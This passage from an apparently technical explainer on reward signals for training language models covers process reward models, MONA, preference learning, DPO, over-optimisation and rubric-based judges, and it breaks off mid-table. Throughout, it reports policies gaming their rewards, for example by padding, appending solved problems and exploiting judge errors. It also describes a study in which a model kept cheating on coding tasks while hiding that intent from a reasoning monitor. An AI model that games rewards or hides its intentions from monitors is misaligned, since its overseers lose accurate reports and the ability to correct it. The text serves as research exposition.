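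Other policies have exploited different flaws in their rewards. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the policy began correct derivations and never finished them. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the policy attempted the given problem and then added another problem with a correct solution, and a reward model that read the whole response gave it full marks. In the same project, when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the policy wrote more and more steps.

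Adding a correct outcome reward to the PRM's scores often doesn't prevent reward hacking. Singh and colleagues still got 4.0% accuracy with both rewards. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, exact rewards on 10% of the data didn't reliably delay the hacking, which in one case began earlier. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), blending the two rewards led to long, repetitive answers and lower accuracy than outcome rewards alone. The policy can raise its combined reward by exploiting the PRM's errors whenever that is easier than solving the problem.

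### Using a PRM without paying for its scores

Agrawal and colleagues bring in the PRM only when every rollout for a question fails. If some rollouts pass the exact check, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. If all fail, each step receives the sum of its own score and those of all later steps:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ of answer $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. VeriGate then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. In the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the timing matters more than the formula. The averages over the six benchmarks are calculated from the published scores.

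| Reward | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check only | 71.11 | 39.80 | 24.8 |
| Product of PRM scores, always | 31.16 | 14.20 | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all rollouts fail | 71.00 | 39.60 | 26.7 |
| Summed step scores, always | 67.70 | 34.00 | 21.7 |
| Summed step scores, only when all rollouts fail | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.8 |

The paper's reported gains of about 20% and 12% for the two model sizes are averages of relative improvements, which small benchmarks inflate. On AIME, the larger model improved from 6.67% to 10.00%, which counts as a 50% gain but is one more problem out of 30. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, averaged 26.6% for the smaller model without any PRM and beat VeriGate on MATH-500.

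VeriGate also relies on the PRM where its scores are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder sets, and questions on which every rollout fails are by definition hard for the policy. The normalisation cancels any trick that shifts or scales all the sums for a question equally, but not one that raises only some of them. The formula can also favour earlier steps over later ones with identical scores. If the PRM gives each step of a four-step answer 0.5, the sums are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so training favours the first two steps over the last two.

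Some evidence suggests that the gated signal is still better than the raw one. On hard questions, the policy trained on the raw product scored 0.51 with the PRM used in training but only 0.03 with a different PRM. VeriGate's policy scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. But both policies solved fewer than 2% of the questions, so the higher score from the second PRM doesn't prove that VeriGate's policy reasons better.

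A PRM can also help choose which rollouts to train on while the exact check supplies all the reward. *Beyond Correctness* does this and reports higher accuracy than either GRPO or the blend. A padded wrong answer may pass the filter, but it still gets no reward. Singh and colleagues tried the most cautious option, which uses the PRM only as a baseline for the outcome reward. A baseline that depends only on the text so far can't change the average update, so errors in the PRM did no harm. The PRM didn't help either, as accuracy was within 0.2 points of ordinary GRPO.

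### Supervising process for the sake of oversight

Some researchers favour process supervision as a way to control how a system reaches its results, apart from any effect on accuracy. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that a system trained only on results may use any method that works, including ones its developers would reject. In their view, training is less likely to encourage hidden plans if people approve each step because they understand it. They also expect process supervision to help with tasks such as long-term forecasting, where results arrive too late to train on.

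Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the idea into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all later rewards, while MONA credits it only with the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of whether the action looks wise in the long run.

Suppose the tutor first writes a quiz and later earns a reward for the student's marks on it. Ordinary training would favour easy quizzes. Under MONA, the marks don't affect the reward for writing the quiz, so the tutor has no incentive to write an easy one unless the overseer approves of it. In one of the DeepMind experiments, a model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. MONA prevented the weak tests that ordinary training produced, without the overseer having to recognise the trick.

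A policy trained this way can't learn a good long-range plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its first steps, and it can still cheat within a single step. The protection also depends on which kind of step score the developer uses. A score based on an overseer's own judgement can offer the protection that Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind. A progress score doesn't, because it measures how much a step contributes to the final reward, so setting an easy quiz counts as progress if it makes high marks more likely. PRMs trained on repeated continuations, PRIME and progressive point matching don't offer it either, because they all pass information about the outcome back to earlier steps.

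Scoring a model's reasoning may make oversight harder. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its intention to cheat was often explicit in its reasoning. A second model, used as a monitor, caught 95% of the cheating when it read this reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer mentioned it, and the monitor became much less useful. As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is to keep graders from seeing the model's reasoning.

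Whether this is an argument against PRMs depends on which steps they score. The tutor's worked solution is part of what the student receives, so a developer who wants its lines to be valid has to judge them somehow. The same is true of an agent's tool calls and its changes to a program. Private reasoning is text that a model writes for itself before it answers, and much of its value for oversight comes from not having been trained to look good. A developer can score the visible steps without scoring the private reasoning.

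The separation isn't perfect. One network writes both texts, so training on the visible steps may also change the private ones. In most of the maths experiments above, the policy's step-by-step text was both its reasoning and its answer. Baker and colleagues penalised signs of bad intentions, whereas a maths PRM penalises bad algebra, and nobody has shown that penalising bad algebra teaches a model to hide its plans. But Tiwari and colleagues' runs show a milder version of the same problem, in which the written steps got higher scores from the grader without becoming better mathematics.

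## Human preferences between answers

Some targets have neither an answer key nor a correct next step. The RLHF Book gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The model can bluntly tell the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. It can also reply more warmly, calling the panic a normal reaction and suggesting a single practice run and one or two points to get across. Both replies contain sound advice, and no program can determine which is better, because tone, taste and helpfulness depend on how a person receives the answer. Similarly, the maths tutor can give two correct explanations of why dividing by a half doubles a number, but only one might make sense to a twelve-year-old.

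Other requests are only partly a matter of taste. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives the example of a request for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". Only a reader can judge whether the poem is good, but a program can check the first letters, so a developer can automatically build preference pairs for that constraint, each with one poem written under it and one written without it.

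People usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one, so developers collect comparisons. But a comparison doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is, or why the rater chose it. A teacher who picks explanation A may find it slightly clearer or far better, and may have picked it for its example or for its friendly opening. The chosen answer can also be wrong, as long as the other one is worse. Some developers ask for more detail. Lambert reports that Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but reduced each response to a plain choice before training the reward model. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, the resulting single score reflects honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface.

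### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. If A scores 2.20 higher than the other answer, A wins 90% of the time, because $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. To fit a reward model, developers usually take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs one number, and minimise $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ over all pairs, where $w$ is the chosen answer and $l$ is the rejected one.

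Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The comparisons therefore can't show whether two explanations of a problem are both good or both poor.

Label noise shrinks the fitted gaps between answers' scores. Suppose that answer A should beat answer B 90% of the time, but misclicks or inattention flip 20% of the labels at random. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted gap is $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$, less than half the true gap of $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. The gap shrinks most when the true preference is strongest.

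| True win rate (%) | True gap | Win rate with 20% of labels flipped (%) | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.41 | 56 | 0.24 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 74 | 1.05 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 79 | 1.35 |

The better answer can't win more than 80% of these noisy comparisons, however good it is, so the fitted reward gap between two answers can't exceed 1.39. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but it barely distinguishes a clear improvement from a much larger one.

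A smaller gap also weakens training. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, the odds of A against B can grow 81-fold if the labels are clean, but only about 8-fold if they are noisy. If a tutor starts by giving the two explanations equally often, it ends up giving the better one 99% of the time with clean labels and 89% with noisy ones. The developer also needs about six times as many labels to establish that A is better with the same statistical confidence when the labels are noisy.

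### Noise, real differences and shared bias

Raters can disagree because of random error, because they want different things, or because a bias affects some of them more than others. Only random error behaves as in the example above.

Much random error comes from pairs of answers that are nearly equal. Lambert shows two ChatGPT answers to the same question that are so similar that any choice between them is mostly noise. More labels average this noise out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) simulated it by sampling 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them contradicted the true ranking. Reward models trained on these noisy labels still improved with more data, following the same general curve as models trained on clean labels.

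Fitting a single reward to everyone's preferences loses real differences between people. If half the students want short explanations and half want long ones, the fitted reward gap between the two is zero, as if everyone were indifferent. If the split is 60 to 40, the gap is 0.41, and a policy trained with a weak KL penalty will almost always write the kind of explanation the majority prefers.

With three explanations, there may be no set of scores that fits the students' preferences. Suppose a third of students rank them A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. A chapter summary from Manning, the book's publisher, makes the general point from social choice theory that no method of combining preferences can meet every fairness criterion at once. More labels from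 the same students won't help, but telling the tutor which kind of student it is teaching might.

A bias that raters share is more dangerous because a policy can exploit it. Suppose raters tend to prefer longer explanations, and each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the fitted score regardless of content. If a correct explanation otherwise beats a muddled one by 2.20, about 440 words of padding cancel the difference. The original comparisons may never have included an explanation that long, but a policy in training can write one. If anything, more labels make this worse, because the reward model learns the bias more precisely.

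Rater agreement, the usual measure of label quality, doesn't distinguish these cases. If two raters each pick the better answer with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

This gives 82% for the clean labels in the example and 62% for the noisy ones. But two raters who always pick the longer answer agree 100% of the time, so a high agreement rate means the labels are consistent, and a developer still has to check whether they are right.

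### What comparisons cost

Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference data, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are spent calibrating the instructions, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model, though this doesn't always happen.

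The price of each comparison depends on how many are usable. A $500,000 contract would work out to $5 per comparison if it produced 100,000 usable ones, and about $15 if it produced 33,000, one for each prompt in InstructGPT's comparison stage. Noise raises the total cost by increasing the number of labels needed, so needing six times as many labels makes the bill six times as large.

Collecting human preferences is also hard to organise. Developers have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and vendors give priority to large or famous customers. According to Lambert, some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. The training pipeline must be ready before the first batch arrives, since the data lose value as the model changes. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contribute to a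 final model.

For these reasons, many new teams use a model's judgements or an off-the-shelf reward model instead, which can save a lot of money. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, all 300,000 labels were based on scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. A $500,000 contract would cover that many human labels only if each comparison cost $1.67 or less.

The main risk of AI-written preferences is systematic bias. Among a thousand human raters, at least some errors cancel out, but a single judge model tends to repeat the same error wherever the same feature appears, and running the judge again doesn't remove it. If a similar model then evaluates the trained policy, the evaluation will probably miss the error too. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mix of human and AI preferences they use, and as of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with both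 its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Training on pairs without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which starts from the same KL-penalised objective as reinforcement learning with a reward model but reaches the same optimum by training directly on the preference pairs.

For one prompt, the objective is

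$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

First, rewrite it as $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL distance is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers.

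Second, solve this equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible for a language model because it would require a sum over every possible answer. The third step avoids this sum because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels.

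Finally, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and fit it to the pairs in the same way as a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that the tutor has doubled the probability of the chosen explanation and halved that of the rejected one. The expression inside the brackets is then 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, which gives a preference of only 53%. To reach 90%, the ratio between the two probabilities must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If each explanation has 200 tokens, the tutor can achieve this by raising the probability of each token in the chosen explanation, and lowering that of each token in the rejected one, by 5% or 6%.

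| | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stages after SFT | Two | One |
| Networks in use while the policy trains | Policy, reference model, reward model and, with PPO, a baseline network | Policy and reference model |
| Answers generated during training | New ones at every step | None |
| Answers the policy learns from | Any that it writes | Only those in the pairs |
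| Main weakness | The reward model may misjudge new kinds of answer | The pairs put no direct limit on other answers |

Much of the extra computing that GRPO needs compared with DPO goes into generating answers. With eight rollouts for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts, GRPO would generate 248,000 answers, and a reward model would score each one. DPO only processes the answers already in its data. In its inventors' own 2023 experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. But in the later comparison at Meta, which used the same signals for both methods, training on fresh answers did better.

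### How the preferred answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the tutor gives the chosen answer 40% of the time, the rejected one 30%, and other answers the remaining 30%. If training reduces the chosen answer to 20% and the rejected one to 1%, the chosen answer becomes twenty times as likely as the rejected one. This is a large improvement in the DPO loss, but 79% of the tutor's answers are now ones that no rater compared.

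Training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can happen even when each run trains on one prompt and one pair of single-token answers. The prompts asked models to agree or disagree with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and the tokens that became more likely included "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

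The cause is how a language model stores the meanings of tokens. It represents the context as one vector and each possible next token as another, and scores each token by the dot product of the two. When the chosen and rejected answers are each one token long, DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

Suppose these vectors have only two numbers, the first of which measures agreement, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−3, 0) and "Yes" at (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1). Adding this to the context vector changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. This happens because subtracting the vectors of two similar tokens removes most of what they have in common, and what remains can point toward the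 opposite meaning.

Training on preference pairs can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They developed a score for how similarly the model internally represents the two answers in a pair, and removed the pairs with the highest scores. This prevented the drop and worked better than the common remedy of adding an SFT term to the loss. Similarity measures based on the answers' wording didn't identify the harmful pairs.

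Likelihood displacement isn't always harmful. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but variants such as "yes" took its place. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that some decline in the probability of chosen answers is expected. The reference model has usually been trained on those answers with SFT, so a policy that moves away from it tends to give them less often. As the chosen answers became less likely in their experiments, answer quality first rose and then fell. A developer therefore has to check which answers are becoming more likely.

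### Why fixed pairs go stale

A set of preference pairs covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three answers and two raters, who compare only the first two answers and disagree about which is better. The DPO loss is then lowest when those two answers have equal probabilities, relative to the reference model. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that gives each 1% of the time and the third answer 98% of the time, because the data contain no judgments of the third answer.

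The same happened in a small test with a simulated decision tree and a single preference pair. DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, shifted substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data and made both sequences in the pair less likely.

Pairs also become less relevant as the policy changes. If raters compared explanations of about 100 words and the trained tutor now writes 300, the old pairs may show that a worked example helps, but they don't show whether a third example helps or confuses. Lambert reports that preference data work best when the answers come from the current model or a close relative, and notes that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Online DPO avoids this problem, but it needs a judge, usually a reward model, to compare the new pairs at every step.

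### Over-optimisation

A reward model can go wrong in a similar way when the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which is known as over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with simulated raters, since human labels would have cost too much. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human and supplied the true scores. The researchers used its preferences to train smaller reward models, then optimised answers against those. They used PPO and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the true reward followed

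$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ isn't the KL coefficient. Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers to choose from. Choosing from more would select worse answers on average. Gao and colleagues found their formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

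Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak answer quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data didn't. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping, keeping the policy from reaching the point where answers get worse. It didn't improve answers at a given KL distance, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

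Random error can't explain these curves by itself. Suppose that the reward is the true quality plus independent noise and that both follow normal distributions. The expected true quality then rises by a fixed fraction of each increase in reward:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in reward is a gain in true quality, so true quality should keep rising, but more slowly than the reward. In the experiments it fell, so the reward models must have had another kind of error, such as a bias that optimisation could exploit, or noise with far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

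In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump-shaped curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. With a weak KL constraint, the models often performed best after only 25% of one pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest declined little with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

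In these runs, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs was a good indicator of answer quality. To decide when to stop training, a developer has to generate answers along the way and have someone judge them.

Aouad and colleagues (2026) added a formula for how the possible gain depends on the amount of data:

$$\text{gain} \;\sim\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

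where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL distance. The reasoning treats training as choosing the best from a set of random draws. The highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Data on $M$ pairs involve at most $2M$ answers, so they can't help to choose among more than that, and a policy within a KL distance of $K$ can be about as selective as someone who picks the best of $e^K$ answers. The tighter of the two limits applies.

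The logarithm makes additional data much less valuable. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%, and doubling the number of comparisons to 600,000 raises it by less than 3% more. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by only about 2.3.

The formula fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels, so it is less certain that returns follow a square root than that they diminish. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. The formula can't give a numerical KL limit for a PPO or GRPO run, because Gao and colleagues had found that PPO uses far more KL distance than best-of-$n$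 for the same improvement. The only errors in the simulated labels were random departures from a model's preferences, so the experiments don't show how much data would help against a bias that human raters share.

### What raters reward by mistake

Lambert lists several such biases. Raters tend to favour answers that agree with or flatter them (sycophancy), longer answers, certain formatting, and answers with a strong opening, regardless of what follows. Training can pass these biases on to the model. Length and formatting are the easiest to detect and correct. Sycophancy is harder because it comes from the raters, and few developers would think to mention it in their instructions. It has also affected released products, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

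Different people could write the prompts and judge the answers, a precaution Lambert credits to a question raised by John Schulman. Someone who has just told an AI tutor that 0.999… is less than 1 may be a poor judge of an answer that says the two are equal. But separating the roles makes long conversations impractical, because the person writing the next message would have to wait for someone else to choose an answer.

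The evidence on length is the most detailed. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier work found DPO makes answers longer throughout training, even after quality stops improving. They tested a correction for length, which changed the balance between quality and KL distance but didn't stop over-optimisation, so the models must have been exploiting other features. Weaker models relied on length more than stronger ones, perhaps because length is easy to learn.

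A confident tone could do similar damage. If raters take confidence as a sign of competence, and the opening of an answer disproportionately affects their choice, the policy can gain reward by starting every answer with an assured claim. A developer can test for this before training by writing pairs of explanations with the same mathematics, one confident and one hesitant, and comparing their scores. The same test works for length and agreement.

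### Reasoning before a preferred answer

Models trained on exact checks usually reason at length before they answer. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) used a preference reward to train models that also wrote out their reasoning, but then replied to ordinary requests, such as for a meal plan or an essay outline. A reward model trained on human preferences scored only the reply, so training did not directly reward the reasoning for looking good.

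Each model has a counterpart trained in the same way but without the reasoning. The table shows the average score on three chat benchmarks after GRPO on about 7,500 prompts. One benchmark is scored from −100 to 100 and the other two from 0 to 100.

| Starting model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after SFT | 31.0 | 34.7 |
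| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after further SFT | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after further SFT | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no SFT | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no SFT | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Reasoning helped in every case, but reinforcement learning does not explain all of the gain. Only one version of the SFT examples included reasoning, and for the first two models the gap was larger before GRPO (4.4 and 6.8 points) than after it. For the two Instruct models, GRPO widened the gap. Models that had learned to reason only on mathematics did poorly at chat, so reasoning learned from exact checks does not automatically carry over.

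The choice of reward model mattered more than the reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning scored 14.8 on chat when trained with a weak reward model and 39.0 with a strong one. The model that scored 39.0 fell from 61.1% to 47.7% on a test of general knowledge after reinforcement learning, although Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can preserve other abilities while improving chat.

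Language models judged most of the chat results, so the judges and the reward model may share some biases. Human evaluators on one benchmark also preferred the version with reasoning to the one without. But the answers grew longer during training, and reasoning changed how the models exploited the reward. Models without reasoning overused surface features such as bullet lists, which a developer can count, while models with reasoning used subtler tricks, such as phrases designed to keep the user engaged.

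## Rubrics and model judges

A preference reduces everything a rater liked about an answer to a single choice, and an exact check covers only what a program can test. For tasks in between, such as medical advice or the tutor's explanations, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model acting as a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. Developers can then see which criteria an answer failed, which they can't learn from a reward model's single score.

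### Scoring one explanation

Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $v_j$ be 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults earns 1.

Suppose a student asks the tutor why dividing by a half doubles a number. The tutor replies, "Six divided by a half is the number of half pizzas in six pizzas. Each pizza has two halves, so there are twelve. Dividing by a fraction always makes a number bigger." The last sentence is false, because 6 divided by 3/2 is 4.

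| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that dividing by a half means counting halves | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Works through a correct example | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses words a twelve-year-old knows | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Makes a false mathematical statement | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The explanation gets 6 of 10 possible points, so its reward is 0.6. Another version of the formula rescales the total to run from 0 to 1, which gives (6 + 4)/(10 + 4) = 0.71. After GRPO standardises the rewards, the advantages are the same either way.

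### Judge errors and rubric errors

If the judge overlooks the false sentence, the explanation earns 1.0 instead of 0.6. A more careful judge would correct this error. The rubric can also leave out something the developer wants. This one doesn't mention length, so the tutor could add two thousand words of digressions to a correct explanation and still earn 1.0. A better judge would give the same score, because every verdict would already be right.

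Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On medical answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

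During training, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical: new credits that were wrong | Science: new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They marked a criterion as met when the answer met only part of it, inferred claims that were not in the answer, or accepted something merely related to what the criterion required.

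The stronger judge reduced the loss of quality caused by the rubric's flaws but did not prevent it. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge and by 2.26 with the weaker one.

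The rubrics' weights may explain this. Criteria that rewarded answers for containing something carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria that checked that statements were true or that unwanted content was absent carried only about 9%. After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and a slightly smaller share of the second kind than before. The link between weight and improvement is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the weights would help.

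### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to adding up the points. A tutor that says "flip the fraction and multiply" without explaining why the number doubles still earns 0.5 if it gives a correct example and uses simple words. A longer rubric gives a response more ways to make up for missing the main point.

In the paper's medical experiment, training Qwen3-4B on summed criteria raised its ordinary score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on physicians' criteria that the training had not used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The reward showed signs of this problem before training. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

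One remedy is to group related criteria and award a group's weight only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it. Suppose the tutor's rubric groups "counting halves" with the absence of false statements, for a weight of 9, and groups the other two criteria for a weight of 5. The pizza explanation then fails the first group and scores 5/14, or 0.36, compared with 0.71 when the points are summed on the same scale.

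Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The loss also doesn't occur in every field. In writing tasks, two judges without a rubric preferred the model trained on summed criteria in almost every comparison.

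### Training with cheap judges

The most detailed evidence in favour of inexpensive judges comes from *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026). *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, an earlier paper by three of the same four authors, mostly tested artificial errors. The 2026 paper uses errors that real judges make, in medical tasks from HealthBench and in legal and finance tasks from the PRBench benchmark.

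They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the medical tasks, and only the 8-billion-parameter model on the others. All runs used GRPO without a KL penalty, for about 100 steps in medicine and 50 in law and finance. They screened 52 models as possible judges and chose 12, ranging from small open models to Grok 4.20. Some runs didn't finish because of unstable services or grading costs, so the researchers excluded those runs from the comparisons.

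Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 served as reference judges and scored the trained models on held-out tasks. They were too expensive to use in training. Any two of them agreed on 84% to 91% of criteria in a medical sample, and two human experts found no errors in 50 of Opus's verdicts.

Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $133.20 with Opus, $0.45 with the open model Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B. At those prices, grading the 96,000 answers in a 100-step run would cost about $12,800, $43 and $8. Most of the saving comes from lower prices per token, since Opus used only 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma.

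Plesner and colleagues then compared two low-cost ways to choose a judge. The first always used Gemma 4 26B, which they picked after seeing the training results. The second used the cheapest judge that agreed with the reference on at least 80% of criteria, or the cheapest overall if none did.

| Choice of judge | Cut in grading cost (%) | Average gap to the best training judge (points) | Share of the possible gain achieved (%) |
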